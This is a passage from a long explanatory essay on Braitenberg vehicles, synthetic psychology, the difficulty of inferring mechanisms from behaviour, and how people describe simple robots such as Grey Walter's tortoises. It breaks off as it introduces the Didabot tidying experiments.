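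Rañó, in *The bio-inspired chaotic robot*, also proves that Vehicle 2b moves like a frictionless ball in a bowl if its sensors are as far apart as its wheels. The height of the bowl at each point is minus half the square of the wheel speed there, so the bowl is deepest where the stimulus is strongest. Like the ball nearing the bottom, the vehicle speeds up as it approaches the source, overshoots it, slows down on the far side, and never comes to rest. In a round, even bowl the ball follows a regular path, but in an irregular one its path can be chaotic, meaning that two balls released from nearly the same point soon end up far apart.

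The robot ran in a fenced square 5.3 metres across, and only its surroundings and the range of its scanner changed between runs. With one square obstacle in the middle, it drove 27 laps in the same direction. With two obstacles on opposite sides, it circled through the two open areas on a less regular path. Rañó then shortened the scanner's range. The robot drove straight until it detected something, then turned away at an angle, much like a billiard ball. Its path showed no clear pattern over more than half an hour. With four obstacles placed irregularly, its path was again erratic, but it still hit none of them.

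Rañó calls the erratic paths chaotic because of how they look and because billiard balls are known to behave chaotically. The paper does not measure how fast neighbouring paths separate. A real robot also has noisy sensors and cannot drive arbitrarily slowly. The runs therefore illustrate the mathematics better than they confirm it, but they show that the same wiring can produce orderly laps in one setting and apparently aimless wandering in another.

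A vehicle's behavior also depends on the other vehicles around it. In the simulations of *Braitenberg Vehicles as Developmental Neurosimulation* (2020), many vehicles of types 2 and 3 responded to the same source and formed tight clusters, side-by-side rows and long curved streams. Vehicles in a dense enough cluster could jam and slow almost to a halt, although each would have kept moving if it had been alone. Someone who saw only the result might think the vehicles wanted to be together.

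Simple vehicles also get stuck in corners, a weakness described in the Sussex notes as their Achilles heel. Suppose Vehicle 3b's sensors respond to walls instead of light. Beside a single wall, one sensor gives a higher reading and the vehicle turns away. If it drives squarely into a corner, both sensors give the same high reading, so both wheels run at the same speed and the vehicle doesn't turn. If both sensors read 1, the wheels stop. Vehicle 2a would also get stuck, because its wheels would run at full speed and press it into the corner.

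Brown University's course notes suggest adding some randomness to the movement, or a timer that cuts off any behaviour that has gone on too long. The notes say that in an animal, we might interpret such an abrupt change as boredom or frustration. Onlookers may therefore attribute these emotions to a robot whose builder added the timer to get it out of corners.

The same notes describe an easy mistake in building these vehicles. Some light sensors give smaller numbers in brighter light. If a builder connects such a sensor to a motor with a wire meant to be excitatory, more light makes the wheel turn more slowly, so the wire is in effect inhibitory. A builder trying to make the aggressive 2b would then get the explorer, 3b.

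### Values and special tastes

Vehicle 3c has four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter. It turns away from hot places, as 2a does from light, and turns towards light bulbs and smashes them, as 2b does. Braitenberg says it seems to dislike the bulbs "with even greater passion" than the heat. He credits this vehicle with values and knowledge.

Rañó points out that Braitenberg doesn't explain how the motors should combine signals from several pairs of sensors. The method can change how the vehicle behaves. Suppose the lamp in the example is as hot as it is bright, so the heat sensors also read 0.8 and 0.5. The light signals alone would drive the left wheel at 5 cm/s and the right at 8, while the heat signals alone would drive the left at 8 and the right at 5. If each motor takes the average, both wheels run at 6.5 cm/s and the vehicle drives straight on, as if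 the lamp were not there. If light counts twice as much as heat, the left wheel runs at 6 cm/s and the right at 7, and the vehicle turns towards the lamp at 0.1 radians per second. An observer who says the vehicle hates light more than it fears heat would then be roughly right about the weighting, although the design contains neither hatred nor fear.

The Brown notes call the word "knowledge" appropriate because programmers often give robots knowledge as procedures rather than statements. A vehicle that turns away from heat suits a world in which heat does damage, and its wiring reflects that fact, though not as a statement. But the knowledge came from the builder, and a vehicle of this type cannot correct it if the world changes.

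In the first three types, a stronger signal through a given wire either always speeds the motor up or always slows it down. Vehicle 4 drops this restriction. In type 4a, a stronger signal speeds the motor up to a certain point and slows it down beyond that. Suppose the wires are crossed, as in 2b, and a wheel's speed in cm/s is 20 times the reading up to 0.5 and 20 times (1 minus the reading) above that. At some distance from the lamp, where the left sensor reads 0.4 and the right 0.25, the right wheel runs at 8 cm/s and the left at 5 cm/s, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp at 0.3 radians per second, as 2b did. Closer in, where the sensors read 0.8 and 0.5, the right wheel runs at 4 cm/s and the left at 10 cm/s, so the vehicle turns away at 0.6 radians per second.

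Such a vehicle may approach a lamp, veer off when the light becomes too strong, circle back and repeat the cycle. Each wire applies the same rule throughout, and the vehicle changes direction because its distance from the lamp has changed, though an observer might describe it as torn between curiosity and fear. Other curves produce other paths. Braitenberg warned that readers would find it hard to imagine their variety, and according to the Sussex notes, one has to run the vehicle to find out what it will do.

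The other kind of Vehicle 4 has thresholds. Its motor does nothing until the signal reaches a certain strength, then starts abruptly. If the threshold is 0.6 and someone slowly brings a lamp closer, the vehicle sits still while the reading climbs to 0.59 and moves off at 0.6. Nothing in the vehicle changes during the wait except the strength of the signal. Braitenberg expected onlookers to say that it had pondered and come to a decision. That would be understandable, since a person making up their mind may also show nothing for a while and then act suddenly.

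### Logic, and marks in the sand

Vehicle 5 has networks of threshold devices between its sensors and motors. Shalizi identifies these as McCulloch–Pitts neurons, simplified nerve cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. Each device switches on when enough of its inputs are on. With two inputs and a threshold of one, it responds if either is on, which is the logical "or". Raising the threshold to two makes it respond only if both are on, which is "and". An inhibitory input can supply "not". A builder can combine these devices to make a vehicle that approaches a lamp only if the lamp is red and no bell is ringing.

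The same parts can provide memory. A device that feeds its output back into itself can stay on after the signal that started it has gone, so the vehicle can respond to a bell that stopped ringing a minute ago. Braitenberg added that a vehicle can also store memory outside itself, by leaving marks in the sand and responding to them when it comes across them again. Shalizi notes that the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky had a similar idea about people's use of external symbols, and that Braitenberg seems to have reached it independently.

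Suppose a vehicle of this sort follows its own tracks in the sand back home. An onlooker who says that it remembers the way will predict its movements correctly until the wind blows the tracks away. The onlooker is subtly over-attributing memory to the vehicle, because the vehicle and the sand together hold the record of the route.

### From selection to optimism

The remaining nine vehicles rely less on particular circuits and more on processes that build or change them. In outline:

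| Vehicle | What Braitenberg adds | What he takes it to provide |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Careless copying of the vehicles that survive | Good designs that nobody planned |
| 7 | Wires that strengthen between parts active at the same time | Associations and concepts |
| 8 and 9 | Built-in circuits for space, movement and shape | Recognition of things |
| 10 and 11 | New combinations of concepts, then wires that record what follows what | Ideas, and a grasp of rules |
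| 12 | A control that limits total activity | Attention and trains of thought |
| 13 | A circuit that predicts what comes next | Foresight |
| 14 | A bias towards the more pleasant predictions | Optimism |

Vehicle 6 is the product of a crude form of natural selection. The builder picks vehicles at random and copies them, occasionally making mistakes, some of which are improvements. Vehicles that destroy themselves or leave the laboratory are no longer copied. The builder can still open a successful vehicle and trace its wires, but did not choose all of them and may not understand why they work. Shalizi observes that Braitenberg makes little use of this evolution until near the end of the book, although it gives him an excuse to introduce ever fancier vehicles.

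Vehicle 7 can learn. Braitenberg imagines a material called mnemotrix, which conducts better between two parts the more often they are active together. If the vehicle repeatedly encounters light and heat together, the connection between its light and heat detectors grows stronger. Eventually light alone may activate the heat detector, and the vehicle turns away from a cold lamp. An onlooker might say that it expects the lamp to be hot. This claim is better founded than calling Vehicle 2a a coward, because a lasting trace of Vehicle 7's past encounters with hot lamps causes the turn.

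A second imaginary material, ergotrix, records the order of events. It conducts in only one direction, and better between parts that are active in quick succession. A vehicle that repeatedly encounters a flash followed by a bang starts to activate its "bang" detector whenever there is a flash. Shalizi traces both materials to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that our idea of cause comes from the habit of expecting one thing after another. Shalizi cannot think of a real material that behaves like ergotrix, but says a few circuit elements could simulate it.

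With so many strengthened connections, activity in one part could spread until everything was active at once. Vehicle 12 prevents this by raising every threshold as total activity rises, so that only the most strongly excited parts stay on. Activity then passes from one group of parts to another, which Braitenberg calls a train of thought. Depending on how the control works, the vehicle's behaviour may become chaotic, and so unpredictable in the long run.

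Vehicle 13 predicts what will happen next, but when its survival is at stake, older circuits inherited from vehicles that survived selection overrule the predictions. Vehicle 14 favours the predictions it would prefer to come true. Braitenberg claimed that this optimism is useful because it helps the predictions come true, though Shalizi thinks the claim mainly shows that Braitenberg was a happy man.

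### Synthetic psychology and its half-serious vocabulary

The subtitle of Braitenberg's book, *Experiments in Synthetic Psychology*, uses "synthetic" in the sense of putting things together. A synthetic psychologist builds a mechanism and finds out what behaviour it produces. In *Planet Braitenberg*, Smart (2020) contrasts this with the usual, analytic approach, in which psychologists start with an existing creature and try to discover the mechanism behind its behaviour.

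Female crickets find a mate by walking towards the male's song, and they respond only to songs with the right rhythm. Researchers had therefore tended to assume that crickets locate a song with one mechanism and analyse it with another. *From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson, 2010) describes a robot cricket that Barbara Webb and her colleagues built with a circuit of just four artificial neurons, meant only to locate the song. Two neurons received sound, one from each side, and two made the robot turn.

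The robot found the song, and it also behaved as if it were analysing it. It did worse when the researchers changed the rhythm, and when several similar songs played at once, it headed for one of them. The timing of the neurons and the distance between the robot's ears made it sensitive to rhythm, without a separate part for detecting it. This doesn't show that real crickets work the same way. Smart quotes a more modest view, that a successful model provides a candidate explanation, which may or may not be the true one. But the robot does establish that behaviour that researchers had taken as evidence of a song-analysing mechanism can occur without one.

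Dawson and colleagues think that synthetic psychologists should also avoid designing for a particular result. One student in Dawson's robotics course built two Lego versions of Vehicle 2 and put a light on one, hoping that the other would follow it in a convoy. It never did, even after she built brighter lights. The robots were affecting each other's movements in complicated ways, but she noticed this only when someone who did not share her plan pointed it out.

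Braitenberg's purpose was partly philosophical. While spending years counting nerve fibres in flies and synapses in mice, he felt his earlier puzzles about the mind fall away. He hoped the book would let the problem of mind "dissolve in your mind", in words Shalizi quotes. A reader who knows how each vehicle works and still feels drawn to call one a coward and another a lover may be less inclined to think that such words must refer to something beyond mechanism.

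Braitenberg was also enjoying himself, so it would be a mistake to read the chapter on Vehicle 3a as a theory of love. He sets the psychological words in capitals, adds that Vehicle 2b is aggressive "obviously", and introduces inhibitory wires because, he says, violence and cowardice are "traits that call for improvement". In a passage reproduced on the personal site benjamin-asdf, he defends fiction as a proper part of science. Smart likewise wants building vehicles to be as much productive play as serious research.

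But the words do fit the vehicles' behaviour. The "coward" and the "explorer" both turn away from a lamp, and as their names suggest, the coward settles somewhere dim while the explorer keeps travelling. Braitenberg also uses such words less jokingly as the wiring becomes more complex. When he says that Vehicle 7 has concepts, he is proposing an account of what a concept might be, and a reader can disagree with it.

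Roboticists who use the same circuits name them after the tasks they perform. Rañó's survey of earlier robots includes some that used Vehicle 2b's wiring to seek a goal and others that used it to wander or avoid obstacles. Shaikh and Rañó (2020), in *Braitenberg Vehicles as Computational Tools for Research in Neuroscience*, describe robots that use Braitenberg's circuits to locate sounds and chemicals or orient themselves in flowing water. Builders of a robot that uses Vehicle 3a's wiring to steer towards a gas leak call the robot a detector, whereas Braitenberg's term for this behaviour is love.

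## The law of uphill analysis and downhill invention

After describing four types of vehicle, Braitenberg drew a lesson that he called the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention (*Vehicles*, p. 20). He argued that little machines are easy to build, and that it is easy to watch everything they do, even when they do more than the builder planned. It is much harder to guess what is inside a machine by watching it from outside. Determining the mechanism exactly is impossible without opening the box, "since there are always many different mechanisms with identical behavior" (quoted by Swarthmore College). He added that, as a psychological consequence, people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

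Later writers often say "synthesis" instead of "invention", and they disagree about what is supposed to be easy. For the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995), in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, the law means that deducing what a machine will do from the parts you put into it is easier than deducing the parts from what it does. For Shalizi, it means that designing a mechanism for some job is easier than finding out how nature does the job. Braitenberg's own version requires less of the builder than either, because he can make whatever he likes and then watch what it does.

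### Building whatever works

The modest version of Braitenberg's law has good support. *Braitenberg Creatures* (Hogg, Martin and Resnick, 1991) describes twelve robots made from Lego bricks that each contain a simple electronic circuit. No single brick does much, but the robots behave in interesting and complex ways.

Predicting what such a robot will do is harder than building it. One has to run Vehicle 4 to see how it behaves, and even Rañó's mathematical analysis left some doubt about whether the loving vehicle settles at its lamp. Dennett's word "deduce" is therefore too strong if it means working out the behaviour on paper.

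Watching a vehicle also has limits. A vehicle with 20 memory devices, each either on or off, can be in about a million states (2^20) and may respond to the same lamp differently in each, so an observer can't see everything it can do in an afternoon.

The more serious objection is that invention is easy mainly when any interesting behaviour will do. Dennett describes how roboticists adjust a robot when it doesn't do what they expected, and make the task harder or easier until they find one it can do. He thinks this is shrewd, and it probably is, but it means that the robots people see are the ones whose builders could change the goal. Dawson's student had a fixed goal, which was to make one Lego robot follow another, and didn't achieve it.

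Suppose a customer asks for a Vehicle 3a that stops right at the bulb. The vehicle in the earlier example creeps past a bulb whose reading never exceeds 0.9. The builder can rewire it so that the wheels stop at 0.9, but it will then stop short of any brighter bulb and still creep past a dimmer one. To make it stop right at every bulb, the builder has to add something, such as a part that detects when the light has stopped getting stronger. Braitenberg did not have to meet a requirement like this, so he could apply the word "love" to whatever the vehicle did.

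An ambitious specification is much harder to meet. Dennett was writing about Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its team wanted it to behave like a human infant and eventually like an adult, with language, curiosity, fear and friendship. Cog had not learned to talk when work on it ended in about 2003.

Invention keeps part of its advantage over analysis even when the inventor has to produce a particular behavior. Someone building a robot that finds a singing cricket can use any mechanism that works, as Webb did with four artificial neurons, but someone studying how real crickets do it has to find the one mechanism they use.

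### Vehicle 6 and makers who do not understand

A person can also make a machine without learning how it works. The builder of Vehicle 6 copies the surviving vehicles carelessly and lets accidents remove the bad copies. Suppose a vehicle has 100 wires and each wire has a 1% chance of being miscopied each time. About 63% of copies would contain at least one mistake. After 50 rounds of copying, about 40 of the wires would no longer match the original diagram, ignoring the effect of selection on which mistakes last.

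A new diagram of Vehicle 6 won't show why a particular wire is there. The wire may keep the vehicle from driving off the table, or it may do nothing and have spread because the same copy contained another mistake that helped. Although the builder invented the vehicle downhill, understanding it takes the same uphill analysis anyone else would have to do, except that the builder can look at every part.

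In a 1994 paper, *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, Dennett explained why designs produced by natural selection are especially hard to understand. When human engineers combine two systems that work well separately, one may interfere with the other in ways nobody foresaw. Engineers therefore try to insulate the systems from each other and give each a single job. Natural selection has no foresight, so it doesn't insulate systems this way. Most of the resulting side effects are harmful, but selection keeps the occasional useful one, so the same part can end up doing several jobs. Hunt (2001) quotes this argument at length in *Dennett*, a commentary for a course at the University of Southampton.

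In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, saw something similar in real hardware when he used artificial selection to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. Several of the cells in the winning circuit had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. They apparently influenced neighbouring cells through some physical property of the chip that an engineer would have tried to keep out of the design.

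Trained neural networks are a present-day example. Their makers choose a layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the strengths of the connections, often billions of them, to reduce the network's errors. The makers can read every connection strength but often cannot explain why the network gave a particular answer.

### Guessing the mechanism from outside

A mechanism is harder to guess when the observer has to consider more possibilities. An observer who knows that a vehicle is one of the four in the table of Vehicles 2 and 3 can identify it by watching it approach a lamp once, because each of the four has a different combination of turn and change of speed.

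A vehicle with even a small logic network could be following any one of billions of rules. If five on/off sensors feed a network that has no memory and switches one motor on or off, the sensors have 32 possible combinations. The motor can be on or off for each, so there are 2^32 possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. Someone who can set the sensors needs only 32 tests to find the right rule, but someone who can only watch has to wait for all 32 combinations to occur, and some may never do so. Even knowing the rule does not reveal how the builder wired the network, because different wirings can produce the same rule.

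Engineers often face this problem with a competitor's product. Dennett defined reverse engineering as interpreting an existing artefact by analysing "the design considerations that must have governed its creation". In his example, an electronics firm buys several of a rival's widgets, runs them, X-rays them and takes them apart. Its engineers ask why a wire is so heavy, or why there is a second layer of insulation, and they assume there is a reason. Dennett knew that engineers sometimes leave pointless things in their designs, but he thought reverse engineers could not even begin without assuming a good rationale for what they find. Clark (2001) quotes Dennett on this point in another commentary from the Southampton course.

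This assumption makes guessing easier than Braitenberg's law suggests. Dennett points out that if five teams each design a wooden bridge to cross the same gorge and carry the same load, the bridges will probably be much alike, because there are only so many good ways to use wood. An analyst who knows the job, the materials and the budget can ignore nearly all of the countless structures that could in principle carry the load.

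Reverse engineering works less well when the analyst doesn't know what a system was meant to do, or when it never had a specification, as with organisms shaped by natural selection. The body does contain some clearly separate parts, such as the kidney and the heart, and Dennett thought reverse engineering in biology would be humanly impossible without them. But he also thought biologists find several functions sharing the same parts at every level.

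Cattell (2001) notes in a third commentary that Dennett turned to Braitenberg on this point. Dennett argued that if it is easier to work from the parts to the behaviour, researchers who want to understand natural systems should do some of their work in that direction, by specifying many small parts, letting them interact, and seeing what the whole does. He called this bottom-up reverse engineering, and included the field of artificial life and computer models of neural networks in it.

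The proposal is a good way to discover mechanisms an analyst might never have thought of, but it is still hard to infer an animal's mechanism from its behaviour, which is the other half of Braitenberg's law. A model that behaves like an animal is only one of many mechanisms that could produce that behaviour. To find out whether the animal uses the same mechanism, researchers still have to look inside the animal or experiment on it.

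### Intervening and opening the box

Braitenberg's observer only watches. An observer who can interfere with a machine learns much faster. Put a lamp straight ahead of a vehicle, so that both sensors read 0.5, and then cover the left sensor so that it reads 0. With the speeds in the earlier example:

| Vehicle | Left wheel (cm/s) | Right wheel (cm/s) | What the observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0 | 5 | Slows down and turns left |
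| 2b | 5 | 0 | Slows down and turns right |
| 3a | 10 | 5 | Speeds up and turns right |
| 3b | 5 | 10 | Speeds up and turns left |

All four were moving straight ahead at 5 cm/s, so an observer could not have told them apart by watching them at that moment. With a piece of tape, the observer can distinguish them immediately.

Interfering with the parts is less informative when there are many of them. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells a joke by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik about how a biologist would repair a radio. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram. The biologist takes a hundred radios, removes one transistor from each, and finds that they make a peculiar buzzing noise. The noise is statistically significant, so the biologist concludes that the transistor is necessary for normal sound.

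Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did something close to this joke. They reasoned that nobody can check whether neuroscientists' methods explain a brain correctly, because nobody knows the correct explanation. They therefore tried the methods on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. According to the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the chip powered the Apple I and II computers, and three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) served as its "behaviour".

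In a simulation of the chip, Jonas and Kording disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study damage to different parts of a brain. A little under half made no difference to any game, and about as many stopped all three from running. The rest stopped only one or two. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong does a simple job, such as helping to add two numbers, that this game happens to depend on and the others don't. A researcher who didn't know this might think the transistor had something to do with the game's characters or objects.

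Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, measured which parts of the chip seemed to influence which others, and searched the combined activity of all the transistors for patterns. They found real structure, including signals connected with the chip's clock, but concluded that the methods did not "meaningfully describe the hierarchy of information processing" in the chip. Their data were far more complete than any we have for a brain, so more data would not obviously have helped.

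Opening the box is still useful. Enthusiasts made the simulation possible by photographing the chip and tracing its circuits, as Lazebnik's engineer does with the radio, and their reconstruction was good enough to run the games. The missing step was getting from a complete wiring diagram to an explanation, which is hard for engineers too, according to Brown University's notes. Jonas and Kording had also deliberately set aside what they knew about computers. An engineer who looked for a part that adds numbers would have done much better.

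It is less clear how far the result applies to brains. *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, from Stanford University, points out that one can describe a chip by working out what each module does and then how the modules connect. Nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has that sort of hierarchy. If it doesn't, the methods could work better or worse on a brain than on a chip.

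### Loving the light and fearing the dark

Some mechanisms are impossible to tell apart from outside, however long one watches. Vehicles 3a and 2a both have uncrossed wires, but light slows 3a's wheels and speeds up 2a's. If 2a's light sensors are replaced with darkness sensors, an observer can no longer distinguish the two vehicles. A darkness sensor gives a reading of 1 minus the light, so it reads 1 in complete darkness and 0 in the brightest light.

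Put each vehicle in turn in the same place, with the lamp ahead and to the left:

| Vehicle | Left reading | Right reading | Left wheel (cm/s) | Right wheel (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a with light sensors | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 | 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 |
| 2a with darkness sensors | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |

The two vehicles' wheel speeds match here and everywhere else, because 1 minus the light is the same number whether the wire or the sensor subtracts. If they start from the same spot, they will always follow the same path. By Braitenberg's naming, the first loves the light and comes to rest near it, while the second is a coward about the dark and slows down only where there is hardly any.

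The same substitution works for the crossed vehicles. An explorer with light sensors (3b) moves exactly like an aggressive vehicle (2b) that attacks darkness. So an onlooker who describes every movement correctly can still explain it as either love of one thing or fear of its opposite, or as either curiosity or aggression.

Covering the sensors with tape doesn't distinguish these vehicles either. A covered light sensor reads 0 and a covered darkness sensor reads 1, and in both cases the wheel runs at 10 cm/s. To tell the vehicles apart, the observer has to open the box and cut a wire. The light-lover's wheel then runs at full speed because nothing slows its built-in drive, while the wheel of the vehicle that fears the dark stops.

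Even then, the choice of words remains partly open. One engineer might call a part that gives smaller numbers in brighter light a light sensor with reversed output, and another might call it a darkness sensor. They would agree about every component and voltage, and still have no reason in the circuit to prefer "loves the light" to "fears the dark".

Braitenberg's claim that many mechanisms share any given behaviour is also trivially true, because a builder can always add a wire that leads nowhere or two parts that cancel each other out. A sensible observer ignores such additions by preferring the simplest mechanism that fits. This doesn't help with the light and dark vehicles, because neither is clearly simpler than the other.

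### Moore's experiments on sealed machines

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. His paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* covers machines with a limited number of internal states. The current state determines the output and, together with the next input, the next state. A Vehicle 5 whose sensors and motors are all either on or off fits this description, but vehicles whose speeds vary smoothly don't strictly fit it.

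Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows nothing in advance about its size. A box with a button and a lamp that stays lit through a thousand presses may contain only a battery and a bulb, or it may also contain a counter that will switch the lamp off at press 1,001. A longer experiment would rule out that counter but not one set to a higher number.

The experimenter can do much better with some prior knowledge. Moore showed that if the experimenter knows that the machine has at most a certain number of states and can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment will identify the smallest machine that behaves the same way. The experiment cannot distinguish that machine from a larger one with redundant parts whose behaviour is always identical.

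"Long enough" can be very long. With two buttons, one lamp and four states, there are about a million ways to draw the machine's diagram (4^8 × 2^4). With ten states there are about 10^23. If the machine is a combination lock whose lamp lights only after one particular sequence of 20 presses on two buttons, there are again about a million sequences to try. At one press a second, an unlucky experimenter would see the lamp stay off for twelve days.

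Moore also showed that an experiment can destroy the information it was meant to reveal. The machine below has two buttons. The experimenter knows its full state diagram but not which state it is in.

| State | Lamp | Next state after red | Next state after blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | On | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the lamp is off and the machine is in state 1, but the experimenter doesn't know the state. If the experimenter presses red, the lamp comes on, so the machine was in state 1 or state 3. Both lead to state 4, so nothing that happens afterwards can show which it was. If the experimenter presses blue instead, the lamp stays off, which leaves states 1 and 2, and both of those lead to state 3. Red therefore rules out state 2 and blue rules out state 3, but pressing either button makes it impossible to rule out the other state. With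 two identical boxes in the same state, the experimenter could press red on one and blue on the other, but someone studying a particular animal or person has only one copy.

Moore's results therefore both support and limit Braitenberg's claim that outside observation cannot determine the exact mechanism. An experimenter who has a good idea of a machine's size, and enough time, can find out everything about how it will behave. But the experimenter still cannot tell which of the equivalent mechanisms produces the behaviour or, sometimes, what state the machine was in before the experiment began.

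### Why overestimation is a separate claim

If many mechanisms fit the same behaviour, some are simpler than the real one and some are more complex, so people won't necessarily overestimate a machine's complexity and could also underestimate it. An observer who always chose the smallest machine consistent with what she had seen would never overestimate the number of states, because the real machine is also consistent with it and so has at least as many states as the one she chose. She would often underestimate the number, for example by mistaking the combination lock for a lamp that doesn't work.

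Braitenberg based the claim on the difficulty of analysis rather than the impossibility of an exact answer. An analyst has to search for the mechanism, while an inventor goes straight from the parts to the behaviour, so the same mechanism seems more complicated to the analyst. This is plausible, but it assumes that people treat their own effort as a sign of the machine's complexity. They might equally give up and call the behaviour random or instinctive, which would usually underestimate that complexity. Someone who watched Rañó's robot bounce around its pen for half an hour could reasonably have thought that it was moving in random directions.

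People have certainly underestimated the complexity of some mechanisms. In 1966 Seymour Papert, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that a group of students build a large part of a visual system over one summer. Researchers then spent decades on the problem, which was easy to underestimate because seeing is so effortless.

One reason to expect observers to overestimate simple robots in particular, and a better one than the difficulty of analysis, is that they may credit a machine with complexity that belongs to its surroundings. *The Roots of Forward Engineering*, on LibreTexts, recalls the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon's parable of the ant. An ant crossing a beach follows a complicated path because the beach is full of obstacles, though the ant itself may be following quite simple rules.

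A machine's surroundings can also include other machines. Dennett reports that the roboticist Maja Matarić showed a video of her robots moving through the laboratory together and remarked that they were flocking, "but that's not what they think they're doing". The robots did not represent the flock, and an analyst who searched one of them for a part responsible for flocking would not have found it.

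Another reason is that some cues give an impression of a mind almost automatically. Cog's cameras would turn to a person who entered the room and follow them. According to Dennett, this unsettled even people who knew that the cameras could not yet see in any meaningful sense. He thought the involuntary conclusion that "there is somebody there" is often right in nature, where things that follow us with their eyes are usually animals. It is likely to be wrong about a robot built only to follow people with its cameras.

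For these reasons, people are likely to overestimate the complexity of small machines with lifelike movements, and less likely to overestimate that of machines that do something difficult without drawing attention. Whether people do overestimate has to be tested, and the test needs an agreed way to compare their descriptions of a machine with its actual mechanism.

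## What people say about machines whose wiring is known

Someone watching Vehicle 2a might call it afraid, suppose that it remembers lamps that hurt it, or decide not to frighten it with a torch. A person can do any one of these without the others. An engineer who soldered its wires can still call it a coward, and an onlooker who never mentions fear may be convinced that it has a map inside. So it helps to distinguish the words people use about a machine, the machinery they suppose is inside it, and how they treat it. Braitenberg's claim that people overestimate complexity is about the supposed machinery, but most of the evidence is about the words people use.

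### Grey Walter's tortoises

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, had built two small wheeled robots called Elmer and Elsie by the end of 1949. He suspected that a brain's abilities depend more on how richly its parts are connected than on how many it has, so he used as few parts as he could. Each "tortoise" had two valves (the glass amplifiers that came before transistors), two relays, two motors, a light sensor and a switch that closed when something pushed the shell. One motor drove the front wheel and the other steered it. The light sensor turned with the wheel, so it always faced the way the tortoise was going.

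*Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* (Boden) gives the rules that link light to the motors. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) reprints Walter's notes, which explain what happens when a tortoise's shell touches something.

| Situation | Driving motor | Steering motor | What the tortoise does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Half speed | Full speed | Wanders in loops |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Heads towards the light |
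| Bright light | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |
| Pressure on the shell | Changes speed about once a second | Switches on and off about once a second | Butts, turns and recoils until free |

Walter described the results in words normally used for animals and people. When he put a tortoise midway between two equal lamps, it went to one and later to the other. He called this free will, in the sense of unpredictability, and explained that the turning sensor detects one lamp before the other. At a scientific meeting, according to Boden, Elsie showed "an unseemly fascination with women's legs", presumably because nylon stockings reflected the light.

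The tortoises even appeared to get hungry. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers weakened, and a lamp that had been bright enough to repel a tortoise began to attract it. Walter put a lamp and a charger in a hutch so that a tortoise would go in when its battery was low and come out once it had recharged. A BBC newsreel told viewers that Elsie ran home to her kennel when her batteries began to fail. Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked, and thinks someone almost certainly disabled the steering to make Elsie drive straight in for the camera. Walter admitted that most tortoises would run out of power if left alone.

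Another newspaper report overstated both what was inside the tortoises and what they did, crediting them with memory and the ability to climb stairs. A wiring diagram can expose a mistake about the parts, but someone also has to check whether the machine behaved as described.

Holland examined long-exposure photographs in which a candle on the tortoise's back traced its path. One shows Elsie approaching a lamp and circling it at a distance. A caption from Walter's institute says she was looking for the best level of light, and compares this to the moderation that classical philosophers recommended. Holland points out that the path does not show whether the bright-light rule ever took effect. Elsie could have made the same circles by repeatedly losing sight of the lamp and finding it again, in which case she was trying to reach the lamp and missing.

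### A tortoise in front of a mirror

Walter had connected a small headlamp to the steering motor so that he could see when the motor was running. The lamp had an unplanned effect when a tortoise faced a mirror. The tortoise's sensor picked up the reflected light and the motor stopped, which put the lamp out. With no light reaching the sensor, the motor started again and the lamp came back on. Walter wrote in 1950 that the tortoise flickered and jigged at its reflection, and that a biologist who saw an animal do the same could fairly credit it with recognising itself. In his 1953 book, *The Living Brain*, he compared the tortoise to "a clumsy Narcissus".

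He knew exactly how the loop worked. He argued that the tortoise made this movement always and only when it was responding to itself, which is the kind of evidence a biologist might accept from an animal. The argument is better as a warning about such evidence than as a case for self-recognition in tortoises, because nothing in the circuit distinguishes the tortoise's own lamp from any other lamp that goes out when the sensor turns to it. If someone behind a screen switched a torch off each time the tortoise faced it, the tortoise should flicker in the same way.

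It is also unclear how often the mirror dance took place. Holland examined a photograph of Elsie at a mirror and found that it does not match Walter's drawing of the dance. By far the brightest light in the picture is the candle on her back, which stayed lit whatever her motors did. Her regular zigzag along the glass looks more like the path of a tortoise approaching the candle's reflection, bumping into the mirror and backing off. Holland allows that a real dance may have happened on another occasion.

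The University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises* describes how Holland and others built two replicas of a surviving tortoise, starting in 1995. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, a web page on the photographs, reports that its writer visited the replicas in 2009 and was told that they did not satisfactorily reproduce the behaviour. This remark is only weak evidence against Walter's account, because it is second-hand and the replicas copied a tortoise from a later batch. Still, no known photograph clearly shows the dance on which the most famous description of a tortoise's inner life is based.

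### Robots that seem to tidy up

Walter wrote in his notes that a tortoise heading for a lamp would butt light obstacles out of its way, and sometimes seemed to arrange them neatly against the wall. He called this "tidy behaviour" and attributed it to simple reflexes acting together. Maris and te Boekhorst (1996) studied a purer case with robots called Didabots, which Pfeifer and Scheier (1998) describe in detail in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*.

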